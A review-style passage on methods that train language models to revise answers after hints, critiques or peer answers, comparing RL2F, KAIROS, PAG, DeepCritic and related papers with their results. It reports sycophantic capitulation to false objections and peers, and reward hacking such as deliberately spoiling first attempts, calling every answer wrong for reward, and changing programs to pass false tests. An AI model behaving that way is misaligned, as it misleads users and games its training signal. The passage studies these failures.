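In the pens problem, an author that answers 180 might get the hint "You counted the pens the teacher bought. What happened to them next?" If it then answers 160, it earns the full reward.

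The teacher can be a copy of the author, because its hints are useful due to its having the solution, not to greater ability. Klissarov and colleagues used a text search and a model as judge to check how often teachers gave the answer away, and together these flagged 0.3% of cases. A right answer earns the same reward on any turn, with no bonus for fixing an earlier mistake. The author therefore gains nothing by spoiling its first attempt on purpose, a strategy that the chart-drawing model in *MM-ReCoder* used.

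Klissarov and colleagues first tested RL2F on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. They trained it on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 500 others from the same set. They compared RL2F with supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions and with single-turn reinforcement learning, which rewards one answer per problem and involves no teacher. All three methods improved the first answer by similar amounts. Once the teacher began giving hints, the RL2F model's lead over the other two grew with every turn.

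Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model that reasons before answering, on a private set of harder maths questions. They tested it on HardMath2, a set of applied maths problems written by students in a graduate class. With several turns of hints, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, while single-turn training helped only slightly. They plot the results of both tests but don't give the exact numbers.

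In the plots, a problem counts as solved once the author has given the right answer on any turn. The conversation then stops, so the author cannot change a right answer to a wrong one, and its keep rate is 100% by design, as in the *Feedback Friction* tests.

The comparison also lacks a control in which the model retries without hints. An author that tries something new on each turn will solve more problems than one that repeats itself, even if the hints are useless. Repetition was a problem for the untrained Flash. In one conversation printed by Klissarov and colleagues, Flash received two hints about a differential equation and gave the same wrong answer three times. The RL2F version changed its answer after each hint and was right on the third attempt. Some of RL2F's gain could come simply from trying something else, and the plots don't show how much.

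### Three related methods

Three other papers also train models on feedback given after failure. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closely related to RL2F, from the same laboratory. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RL from Text Feedback. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback only on problems where every attempt fails.

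| Method | Who gives feedback | When | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL2F | A copy of the author that sees the solution or test results | After each wrong answer | A right answer within the turn limit |
| Social Meta-Learning | A fixed copy of the author, or a stronger model, with the same information | After each turn until the author succeeds | A right answer within four turns, discounted by turn |
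| RL from Text Feedback | Qwen3-235B, a much larger model | After a wrong first answer | A right answer on either turn, plus copying the revised answer or predicting the critique |
| MulFeRL | GPT-4o | After all eight attempts fail | A right answer in the required format, plus a preference for new successes over old failures |

Cook and colleagues provide better evidence than RL2F that the author model uses what the hints say. After each hint, they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. This probability rose as hints accumulated in a model fine-tuned on successful conversations, but showed no clear trend in the untrained model. They also gave single-turn reinforcement learning four times as many attempts per problem, to match the extra text generated in conversations. It performed as well as multi-turn training on the first turn but fell further behind as the conversation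 went on.

Cook and colleagues' method can also teach the author to ask for help. In a preliminary stage, they replaced some of the author's wrong attempts with useful questions to the teacher. In a later test that revealed problems piece by piece, the resulting model was more than five times as likely as the original to ask a clarifying question, and it guessed less often.

Song and colleagues instead aim to improve the answers a model gives without feedback, because users often want a good answer straight away. Ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning did little to improve these answers. On Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles about who is lying, Llama-3.1-8B's first answers were right 35.2% of the time after multi-turn training and 37.3% after single-turn training. Training the model to write its revised answer without seeing the critique raised first-answer accuracy to 80.2%, and training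 it to predict the critique raised it to 88.0%. On MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, these two methods beat single-turn training by two to eight points, depending on the training problems.

Copying the revised answers requires a change to GRPO, which provides no training signal when every answer in a group is right. If each revision has a 95% chance of being right with a helpful critique, all eight revisions in a group will be right about two-thirds of the time. Song and colleagues instead compare each revision with the average score of the first answers. If a quarter of the first answers were right, a correct revision gets a credit of 0.75, even when every other revision is also correct.

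To test whether the content of the critique helped beyond revealing that the answer was wrong, they also replaced the critique with a sentence that gave only the verdict. Full critiques generally worked better. But Song and colleagues point out that a multi-turn reward doesn't force the author to use them. Training could run the same way with meaningless text in place of the critique, and the author might learn to ignore critiques.

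MulFeRL uses critiques to train on problems that would otherwise provide no training signal. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, GPT-4o writes one critique of the group and the author model makes eight new attempts, for up to two rounds. If only some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO compares them as usual. If all eight succeed, training makes them more likely relative to the failed ones. Qwen3-4B averaged 68.4% after this training and 61.2% after GRPO on eight sets of maths, science and general questions, answered without feedback.

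Li and colleagues also tried weaker critics during training. With feedback from Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, MulFeRL's average fell to 61.3%, about the same as GRPO without feedback. RL from Text Feedback fell to 58.4%, so poor critiques in training may be worse than none. However, these figures measure how well the author model answers alone, so they provide little evidence of whether it can recognise a poor critique.

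### What an author can learn from objections that are always right

During RL2F training, hints arrive only after wrong answers, so the author can tell that its answer was wrong without reading the hint. Klissarov and colleagues describe the presence of feedback as "an augmented reward observation". The author never earns anything by keeping its answer after an objection, so it can earn the full reward while dropping its answer whenever someone objects. In signal detection terms, the best threshold for accepting the claim "your answer is wrong" is as low as possible.

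The same habit could greatly reduce accuracy with other critics. Suppose an author is right 80% of the time and a user challenges every answer. If the author always changes its answer, all of its correct answers become wrong, and its accuracy falls to at most 20%.

The printed conversations suggest how this habit might develop. After a hint about the differential equation, the untrained Flash wrote that it should stick with its answer and gave a reason for discounting the teacher's argument. It was wrong to do so, and RL2F would discourage such a reply. But an author needs to give a reasoned defence when a critique is invalid, and RL2F includes no conversations in which a defence is rewarded.

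The harm may be smaller than this argument implies, for two reasons. First, training on wrong answers might leave the author's behaviour on right answers largely intact, especially if it can already tell right answers from wrong ones. Second, the hints are reliable only about the verdict. The teacher has the solution but can still misdiagnose the mistake, so the author has some reason to check the explanation.

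One of the printed hints seems mistaken. The teacher told the untrained Flash that one part of its solution could take the required value at one end of an interval. In the RL2F model's later, correct answer, that part is zero and takes the required value at neither end. Flash noticed that the teacher's comments seemed contradictory, but still didn't solve the problem. An author trained on such hints might learn to question a critic's reasons but still accept every claim that the author has made a mistake.

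All of this is inferred from how the training works. None of the four papers' main experiments presents a trained author with a false objection to a correct answer. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their method could encourage sycophancy and leave the question to later research. In the work on rewards, the closest measurement comes from COBALT, where training on true test results was followed by a large increase in programs changed to satisfy false tests. An experiment with unreliable peers comes closer to testing the worry.

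### Peers that may be wrong

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a simulated quiz in which the model sees other players' answers before giving its own. The players don't give reasons, so the model can judge their answers only by its own knowledge and by how those players answered before.

The author first answers each multiple-choice question alone. Song and colleagues then write answers for three to six peers, based on the author's answer. The peers can behave in three ways.

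| Peers' behaviour | If the author was right | If the author was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Repeat its right answer | Repeat its wrong answer |
| Hard opposition | Give the most plausible wrong answer | Give another plausible wrong answer |
| Easy opposition | Give the least plausible wrong answer | Give the right answer |

KAIROS thus includes peers that approve a wrong answer, a case that the balanced training sets for preference optimisation left out. The author also sees four earlier rounds, and each peer agreed with it in between zero and four of them. Song and colleagues call the rate of agreement the peer's trust level, but it indicates reliability only if the author was usually right.

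"Resistance" is another name for the keep rate, and "utility" is another name for the fix rate. A third measure, "robustness", is the relative change in accuracy after the author sees its peers. If accuracy falls from 60% to 54%, robustness is −10%.

Before any training, a history of agreement made Qwen2.5-14B much easier to mislead. With easy opposition, its keep rate fell from 73.6% when the peers had never agreed with it to 51.2% when they always had. Its fix rate rose only from 67.1% to 72.5%. If these changes are counted as accepted critiques, its d′ fell from about 1.07 to 0.63. The model changed its answer more often when the opposing peers had agreed with it before, although that history was no evidence of who was right this time. When peers supported a wrong answer, the model fixed it less than 10% of the time, whatever their history.

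### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on KAIROS

Song and colleagues tried two prompts. One told the model to be confident and examine its peers' answers critically, and the other asked it to reflect on its answer and revise it. They also fine-tuned models on correct replies and trained others with GRPO, using questions from different datasets. GRPO worked best when the model saw its peers' answers during training, could reason freely and was rewarded only for a correct final answer. Rewarding the model for reasoning as a debate between several inner voices didn't help.

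The table gives average accuracy over the nine question sets as percentages, first alone and then with peers.

| Model | Untrained | Confident prompt | Fine-tuning | GRPO without peers | GRPO with peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.9 → 48.8 | 56.1 → 47.9 | 50.2 → 47.1 | 62.7 → 53.8 | 61.7 → 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5 → 52.3 | 65.7 → 54.1 | 56.7 → 44.0 | 72.7 → 57.7 | 70.3 → 65.5 |
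| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.0 → 58.4 | 68.2 → 62.5 | 65.3 → 48.8 | 77.5 → 65.5 | 76.4 → 71.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.9 → 43.8 | 48.4 → 44.7 | 44.8 → 39.3 | 58.2 → 50.2 | 55.7 → 51.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.5 → 52.5 | 61.0 → 53.0 | 48.9 → 42.1 | 63.8 → 56.1 | 63.8 → 57.3 |

Every model reached its highest quiz accuracy after GRPO with peers. Much of that gain probably doesn't come from the peers, because GRPO trains the model to reason before answering, while the standard test prompt asks only for the answer. On the maths questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.2% alone before training, 67.0% with the confident prompt and 71.2% after GRPO with peers.

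The two GRPO columns make a fairer comparison, because both versions of each model learned to reason and only one practised with peers. Practice with peers slightly lowered accuracy for four of the five models when they answered alone, but it raised accuracy in the quiz for all five, by one to eight points. An author can apparently learn to cope with unreliable peers, at least when training and test use the same kind of peer.

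Fine-tuning did worst, probably because it taught models to copy their peers. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B kept 100% of the right answers that its peers supported, up from 81.0%, and Llama-3.2-3B fixed 94.5% of its wrong answers when its peers gave the right one, up from 44.1%. A model that repeats whatever its peers say would also make these gains. Averaged over all conditions, fine-tuning raised the share of wrong answers fixed by 6.6 points but lowered the share of right answers kept by 16.3. The prompt to reflect did little better. It averaged 48.2% accuracy in the quiz, below the untrained models' 51.2%.

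### Did GRPO make the models less robust?

Song and colleagues say in their abstract that the best version of GRPO made models less robust to social influence than the untrained ones, but in the main text they call the trained and untrained models comparably robust. The results for individual models are mixed.

| Model | Relative change with peers, untrained | Relative change with peers, after GRPO with peers |
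|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.8% | −6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −10.6% | −6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −8.7% | −6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −8.5% | −8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.0% | −10.2% |

Two models became less robust by this measure and three became more robust. The average fell from −6.6% to −7.5%, mostly because of Qwen2.5-3B.

Even the decline for Qwen2.5-3B may not mean that peers influenced it more. If two models keep their right answers and fix their wrong ones at the same rates, the more accurate model loses more by revising. For example, if the untrained Qwen2.5-3B kept 75% of its right answers, it must have fixed about 25% of its wrong ones to reach 48.8% accuracy with peers. At those rates, the trained model would fall from its starting accuracy of 61.7% to 55.7% with peers, a relative fall of 9.7%. The actual relative fall was only 6.1%.

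The keep and fix rates are a better guide. Song and colleagues report that GRPO left the average keep rate within one point of the untrained models' and improved the fix rate. For Qwen2.5-14B under hard opposition, the keep rate rose from 54.0% to 57.7% and the fix rate from 13.9% to 16.7%. These gains are small, but they don't suggest that the best GRPO training made models more gullible.

### Training only on mistakes

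KAIROS also comes close to testing the worry about RL2F. In one experiment, Song and colleagues trained authors with GRPO and peers only on questions that the author had first answered wrongly. In another, they used only questions on which the author's confidence was below the median. The table gives the Qwen models' accuracy when answering alone and with peers.

| Model | All questions | Low-confidence questions | Wrongly answered questions |
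|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.7 → 57.9 | 60.7 → 52.3 | 60.2 → 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3 → 65.5 | 70.8 → 56.8 | 71.5 → 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 → 71.5 | 74.8 → 60.5 | 73.0 → 52.2 |

Authors trained only on their mistakes did nearly as well alone as authors trained on all the questions. But when they saw their peers, they lost 13 to 21 points, compared with four to five for authors trained on all the questions. The effect was weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost about nine points instead of four on the six question sets outside reasoning.

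As with RL2F, the likely explanation is that when every first answer in training is wrong, peers that support it are always wrong too, and only peers that disagree can have the right answer. The author can learn to side with peers that disagree, and then give up right answers in the quiz. Some of the loss may come from having fewer training questions, but halving the questions by confidence did less damage, even though uncertain answers are probably wrong more often than average.

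This is the best evidence here that the worry is realistic, though it doesn't test RL2F. KAIROS peers state an answer, which the author can copy, while RL2F's teacher gives hints that the author has to use to work out an answer. RL2F may therefore teach more useful skills along with the same bad habit.

### Learning whom to trust

An author model that can't check a claim can still judge it by how often its source has been right. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains author models to use this evidence. Unlike the tests in KAIROS, its tests give peers histories that differ in accuracy.

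Zhou and colleagues began by showing that an outcome reward isn't enough. They used GRPO to train small models alongside two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, with five earlier rounds as evidence of which was which. They then swapped the peers' roles in the final round. A model that relied on the history should have adopted the formerly reliable peer's wrong answers, but accuracy mostly changed little. For Qwen2.5-3B on maths questions with the peers' reasoning included, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 81.1%. The models had learned to pick the more convincing answer and largely ignored the history.

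When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to 48.7%. If the peers gave only their answers, it fell from 73.0% to 5.4%, although the same model reached 64.9% when it trained and answered alone. The reward had again allowed a shortcut, because one peer was always right in training and the author could choose between two answers without working out its own. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 37 questions, but a fall of this size is unlikely to be chance.

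Epistemic Context Learning keeps the author from ignoring the history by dividing the work into two stages. In the first, the author receives only the earlier rounds. It describes each peer and names the most reliable one, earning a reward if it chooses correctly. In the second, it receives its own description, the new question and the peers' answers, and earns a reward for a correct final answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B with one reliable peer.

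| Training | Maths, answers only | Maths, with reasoning | Code, answers only | Code, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, reward for the final answer | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| One stage, extra reward for naming the reliable peer | 62.2% | 75.7% | 55.4% | 82.4% |
| Two stages, reward for the final answer | 75.7% | 94.6% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| Two stages, extra reward for naming the reliable peer | 81.1% | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |

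The extra reward helped only when the author couldn't see the new question yet. In a single stage, it lowered accuracy in all four tests. Zhou and colleagues found that the author was guessing from the current answers which peer was reliable. This earned the reward without using the history.

A harder version of the task had four peers, three of which gave wrong answers supported by subtly flawed reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B reached 90.0% with the two-stage method, compared with 78.9% for a version that trained without the history and 70.0% for one that worked alone. On GPQA the figures were 70.0%, 62.5% and 55.0%. These tests had only 90 and 40 questions, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

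Relying on track records works badly when a good source makes a mistake. With the two-stage method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40% when the peers swapped roles. Trusting the record is reasonable for an author that has no other evidence, but it allows a critic with a good record to mislead the author. The method's main tests always include one strong peer, so they don't show that it prevents the collapse when everyone is wrong. The method is good for choosing between sources, but an author that faces a single critic with no record still has to judge the critique itself.

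### Debates that do not reward listening

An outcome reward can also fail to teach the author to engage with its peers. In a debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A model that can already solve the problem gets the full reward whether it weighs the others' arguments or ignores them.

Reading other agents' answers may not help much anyway. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier proof about identical agents that give every answer equal weight. If each agent gives the right answer 60% of the time, then on average 60% of the answers it reads will also be right, so reading them leaves its average belief in the right answer at 60%. The debate can sway an agent in either direction on a particular question, but it doesn't help on average. For debate to help, right answers have to carry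 more weight than wrong ones.

Stated confidence could supply that weight, but Zhu and colleagues warn that agents may ignore one another's confidence or respond to it badly, even when it is accurate. They address this by training agents within the debate, with one reward for correct answers and another for confidence that matches accuracy. This gives each agent better evidence about which of the others are likely to be right, but it doesn't directly reward using that evidence. An agent that can solve the problem alone therefore has little incentive to use the others' answers.

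## Training a verdict before the revision

A reward for the final answer is the same whether the model judged well or got lucky. Some methods therefore make the model state a verdict, such as "this answer is wrong", before it revises, and train it to get that verdict right.

An author can give a verdict on its own answer, on the critique or on a proposed revision. Suppose the author answers 180 to the pens problem because it did not subtract the 20 pens. The critic objects that 15 times 12 is 190 and proposes 190 as the answer.

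| Verdict | Is it true here? | What a trainer needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "My answer is right" | No. The subtraction is missing. | An answer key |
| "This critique is right" | No. 15 times 12 is 180. | A judgement of the critic's claims |
| "This revision is better" | No for 190, yes for 160. | An answer key, applied to both answers |

The author should reject the critic's diagnosis and still change its answer. A single verdict on the whole critique doesn't allow this, because accepting the critique leads to 190 and rejecting it leads back to 180. Most of the methods below train only the verdict on whether the author's own answer is correct, probably because an answer key is enough to score it.

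### Alternating between solving and checking

*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to solve problems and check its own solutions. The model answers, then writes a check that ends in a verdict. If the verdict is "correct", the conversation ends. If it is "wrong", the model answers again. In most of the experiments, the model gets two attempts.

The training data are ordinary maths problems with known answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama3-8B trained on 7,500 problems from MATH, and Qwen2.5-7B on a harder set of about 17,000. Each right answer earns a reward of 1, and so does each verdict that matches the answer key. The second answer also gets a bonus for improving on the first, as in SCoRe. The table gives the percentage of first and final answers that were correct.

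| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | Llama3-8B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, average of four maths sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 61.6 → 62.4 | 32.4 → 32.4 | 34.7 → 35.5 |
| Two answers, no check | 62.1 → 64.0 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| SCoRe, as reimplemented | 61.9 → 63.9 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 34.8 → 37.4 |
| PAG | 62.2 → 65.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

PAG has the highest final accuracy in every column, though it doesn't always gain the most from revision. With Llama3-8B, revising added 1.6 points under PAG and 3.2 under SCoRe, but PAG still finished ahead because its first answers were better.

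Training on two answers with no verdict between them lowers final accuracy by 1.2 to 1.4 points. Part of that difference comes from the bonus and from scaling the rewards for answers and verdicts separately. Without either, PAG still brought the 1.5B model to 64.7%, so the verdict itself added roughly 0.7 points.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues kept the check but had the model revise its answer regardless of the verdict. The model soon stopped changing its answers, which is the collapse that SCoRe is designed to prevent. Writing a verdict evidently isn't enough to prevent collapse if the verdict has no effect on whether the model revises.

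The verdicts improved far more than the answers did. After training, the 1.5B model recognised 91.2% of its right answers and 65.8% of its wrong ones, a d′ of about 1.8. The 7B model recognised 94.2% and 76.4%, a d′ of about 2.3. Before training, the 1.5B model recognised 52.9% of its right answers and only 4.4% of its wrong ones. If every check had contained a verdict, the model would have approved 95.6% of its wrong answers but only 52.9% of its right ones, which is hard to believe. Many of those checks probably contained no verdict that the scoring program could read, so some of the improvement may just come from learning to state one.

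Training must also reward each verdict only for its own accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues let rewards from later turns count towards the verdict, the model began calling every answer wrong. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the first answer and a second attempt each have a chance q of being right. Calling the first answer right ends the conversation and gives an average reward of q. Calling it wrong gives an average of 1 − q for the verdict plus q for the new answer, a total of 1, which is at least as high as q however good the answer is.

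### A verdict of one token

*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reduces the verdict to a single token. After its first answer, the model produces either a token that ends the reply or one that starts a revision.

Training has two stages, both using preference pairs. In the first, the model answers each training problem several times, and the preferred marker is "stop" after a right answer and "refine" after a wrong one. The second stage keeps the pairs for right answers, but for wrong answers, the refine marker followed by a correct solution is preferred over stopping. The loss in both stages combines direct preference optimisation with ordinary imitation of the preferred response. The problems came from GSM8K or from a 50,000-problem sample of an expanded version of MATH.

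Trained to give a verdict before revising, Llama-3.2-1B reached 28.1% on GSM8K, compared with 26.2% for the best fine-tuning method without a verdict. On MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B reached 33.6%, compared with 30.8%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the verdict, because the other methods also left out practice in correcting wrong answers. The ablations test the training procedure instead. Training the model to judge and correct at the same time, rather than in two stages, lowered GSM8K accuracy from 28.1% to 22.6%. Removing the preference loss lowered it by a reported 10.3%.

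The verdicts were only moderately accurate. In about 76% of pairs containing one right answer and one wrong one, the 1B model would give the right answer a higher score for stopping, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0. Learning to correct answers in the second stage slightly weakened the judgement the model had learned in the first.

Lee and colleagues also tested a version of the plain retry, in which they discarded the model's first answer whenever it chose to refine and had it start again. Revising worked better, but the retry may have been at a disadvantage because it used random sampling, while the revisions always took the most probable next token.

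### Imitating examples of checking

PAG starts from models that can already hold a conversation and needs no examples of checks. Two other methods first give the model examples of good checks.

In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 3,111 to 4,614 examples for each of three models. Each example contains up to four attempts at a MATH problem, each followed by a check. Every attempt except the last is wrong and comes from the model's own earlier answers, and harder problems have more failed attempts. The imitation loss covers only the checks and the final correct answer, so the model doesn't learn to reproduce the mistakes. The models then go through reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems.

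Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH500 after imitating just 3,111 examples. Little of this gain can be due to the explicit verdicts, because fine-tuning the same model on an equal number of long solutions from QwQ, a reasoning model, raised it to 80.2%. Such solutions often include informal checks, though, so the comparison doesn't remove checking altogether.

In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) first asked two models that already reason at length to critique their own solutions. The 7B model never produced an informative critique, and the 32B model did so 8.5% of the time. Evidently, a model that expresses doubt during long reasoning can't necessarily assess a finished answer.

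To remedy this, Xu and colleagues trained the smaller models to imitate 1,730 examples, some of them ordinary solutions and the rest critiques. Two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques after being told whether each answer was right. Each critique analyses the solution, suggests improvements and ends with a verdict. If the answer was wrong, a revision follows, and Xu and colleagues kept the example only if the revision was right. The mistakes in these examples came from the large models, so the smaller models didn't practise on their own errors.

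In use, the model critiques and revises its answer until it gives the verdict "correct" or reaches a limit of three rounds for the 7B model and one for the 32B model. The average score over four maths sets and the science questions in GPQA rose from 51.1% to 61.9% for the 7B model and from 64.3% to 75.4% for the 32B model. (The abstract describes gains of 4.4% to 18.2% on AIME, but the results table supports a range of 4.4 to 14.2 points.)

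As an ablation, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same problems without the critiques. These models averaged 53.9% and 71.6%, so the critiques added 8.0 and 3.8 points. The ablation removes the analysis, the verdict and the practice in revising together, so the effect of the verdict alone remains unknown.

On AIME 2024, the 7B model's first answers were 57.3% right, about the same as the 57.1% without critique training, and three rounds of revision raised this to about 66.4%. On GPQA, critique training also improved the first answers, from 24.2% to 33.3%, and revision raised them to 44.4%. But the original model scored only 20.7% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Many of its replies probably had no answer that the scoring program could extract, so some of the apparent corrections may have only fixed the format.

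### Judging the critique

In the methods so far, the author model checks its own answer without an outside critic, and in the main experiments it never receives feedback calling a right answer wrong. An accurate verdict on its own answer should still help against false objections, because a model that has correctly judged 160 to be right has no reason to change it. The verdict helps less when the answer is wrong, because the model then has to determine which parts of the critique are correct.

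Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, train a critic model to re-examine its own critiques. They started from solutions in which people had labelled each step right or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B critiqued each step separately, then wrote a second critique that either tested the first or checked the step in a different way, and merged the two into one longer critique. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate about 4,500 such critiques of whole solutions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for finding the first wrong step or correctly reporting that there was none.

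The examples mostly show the second critique agreeing with the first.

| Step in the solution | First critique judged it correctly | First critique misjudged it, second corrected this |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22,968 | 738 |
| Wrong | 3,535 | 565 |

Only 4.7% of the first critiques were mistaken. A model could imitate this data fairly well by always endorsing the first critique, so an author model that has to deal with unreliable critics would need a more even mixture of correct and mistaken critiques. The second critiques also benefited from hindsight, because Qwen2.5-72B wrote 16 for each step and Yang and colleagues kept one that matched the human label.

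Training made DeepCritic much better at finding errors. Its score, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, rose from 34.1 to 54.1 after imitation and to 67.1 after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored 58.2. When Qwen2.5-7B revised the MATH500 solutions that DeepCritic had rejected, its accuracy rose from 74.0% to 77.2%, but with the untrained critic it fell to 72.2%. These results don't show how much of the benefit came from re-examining the first critique.

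*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for another kind of checker. Without an answer key, Qwen3-32B checked each step of a solution, criticised its own check, and merged the check with the criticism. A 14-billion-parameter model then learned from either the original checks or the merged ones. One version of this model gives only verdicts, and another also explains them. The figures below use the same kind of score as DeepCritic's.

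| Source of the training checks | Verdicts only | Verdicts with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, criticised and merged | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Check selected by a vote of 16 on the overall verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| The same, then criticised and merged | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Check selected by a vote of 16 on every step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Criticising a single check improved the trained model by about two points. Voting improved it more but required many more checks. After a vote had selected the check, criticising it added 0.3 points in one version and subtracted 1.3 in the other. Criticism seems to be most useful when the first judgement takes little compute and is unreliable.

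*MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a separate model judge critiques, and uses prompts instead of training. Several reviewers independently accept or reject an author model's answer and give reasons. A meta-reviewer weighs their comments and makes the final decision. If it rejects the answer, it sends the author model one set of reasons and suggestions, and the author model has to revise even if the meta-review is mistaken. Wang and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because sorting through redundant or conflicting comments might distract the author model from revising. On GPQA, GPT-4o mini scored 48.3% with MARS and 47.5% with a debate between equal models, and MARS used less than half as much text.

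Epistemic Context Learning comes fairly close to training the author to give a verdict on feedback. It rewards the author for naming the most reliable peer before seeing the new question, so the verdict is on the source rather than the claim.

A more direct method would give the author its own answer and an outside critique, have it mark each of the critic's claims true or false, and reward those marks separately from the revision. The separate reward matters because, given what happened in PAG, the author might learn to call every critique valid if doing so gave it another chance to earn points. Labelling the critiques by content would take the most work.

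### Is judging easier than solving?

The case for explicit verdicts depends partly on whether judging an answer is easier than solving the problem. If it is, a model that can't solve a problem might still notice that its own answer is wrong.

PAG's results seem to support this. On MATH500, the trained 7B model answered 80.3% of problems correctly and judged 90.7% of its answers correctly. It would have judged 80.3% correctly by approving everything, so its checks added about ten points. The 1.5B model judged 81.7% of its answers correctly, nearly 20 points more than the roughly 62% it would have reached by approving everything.

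However, models often judge a solution by solving the problem again, so judging can't be much easier than solving. Ma and colleagues found that existing models tended to do this even when told not to. They compared checking by re-solving with examining the solution without re-solving. The table gives the accuracy of checking by re-solving, with d′ calculated from it.

| Model and type of check | Right answers recognised | Wrong answers recognised | d′ |
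|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, solves again | 87.3% | 67.0% | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, examines | 77.3% | 78.2% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, solves again | 90.2% | 67.4% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, examines | 76.2% | 70.1% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solves again | 91.2% | 56.7% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, examines | 82.8% | 68.0% | 1.4 |

Ma and colleagues used the second type in their training examples because it was less biased towards approving answers. Measured by d′, it was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and for Qwen2-7B it was clearly worse. It mostly made the models more willing to reject an answer. This can still be useful, since a rejected answer gets another attempt, but it gives little reason to think the models had found an easier way to judge.

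Evidence from critics also suggests that judging a solution depends heavily on being able to solve the problem. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.4 at finding errors without special training as a critic, well above Qwen2.5-7B (34.1) and not far below DeepCritic (67.1). Judging is probably much easier on tasks like the logic puzzles in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, where the author can check a solution mechanically.

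### Does the verdict control the revision?

A verdict is useful only if the model that wrote the answer acts on it. When the model judges its own answer, the methods above mostly guarantee this, because it can't approve the answer and then replace it. In PAG, S²R and Double-Checker, the procedure ends once the model calls its answer correct. In ReVISE, the marker that states the verdict also stops the reply or starts the revision.

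These rules control whether a revision happens, but not what it contains. An author can correctly decide that 180 is wrong and then answer 140. Its explanation can also contradict its verdict. In an example from Yang and colleagues, DeepCritic writes that a step's final conclusion is wrong, then marks the step correct. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a score based only on the verdict can miss faulty reasoning.

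A verdict on a critique is harder to enforce. If the author always stopped after judging a critique "invalid", it would leave a wrong answer in place whenever the critic was right that the answer was wrong but misidentified the error. The author therefore needs to be able to revise anyway, but then it might reject the claim that 15 times 12 is 190 and still copy 190 from the critique into its revision.

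*ReSeek* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions by searching for information. After each search, the model judges whether the result is useful. If the verdict is "bad", the procedure removes the result from the text the model uses to choose its next action. The instructions also forbid the model to answer straight after such a verdict, so it has to search again. An author could treat critiques in the same way, with rejected claims removed before it revises. But a mistaken rejection would remove good advice, and the author would have no chance to reconsider it.

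### Does rewarding the verdict improve the answer?

ReSeek also rewards the verdict directly. The model gains points if its judgement of a search result matches an "ideal" judgement and loses points if it doesn't. A separate program produces the ideal judgement by scoring how relevant the result is to the correct final answer, with 0.7 as the threshold for "good".

This gives the model feedback after every search instead of only at the end, but the ideal judgement can be wrong. Li and colleagues describe a question about the birth date of the creator of the cartoon *Saddle Rash*. The first search reveals the creator's name, Loren Bouchard, which the model needs to search for the date. Since the result doesn't contain the date, it might score poorly against the final answer, and the model would then learn to discard a result it needs. A reward for judging critiques could go wrong in the same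 way if it treated a critique as invalid for not leading directly to the right answer, even though the critique pointed out a real error.

S²R tests more directly whether rewarding verdicts leads to better answers. After the imitation stage, Ma and colleagues tried one reward that scored only the final answer and another that scored every attempt and every verdict. The table gives average accuracy over seven maths sets.

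| Model | After imitation | Reward for the final answer | Reward for every attempt and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 40.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 42.4% | 44.1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.3% | 62.4% | 62.0% |

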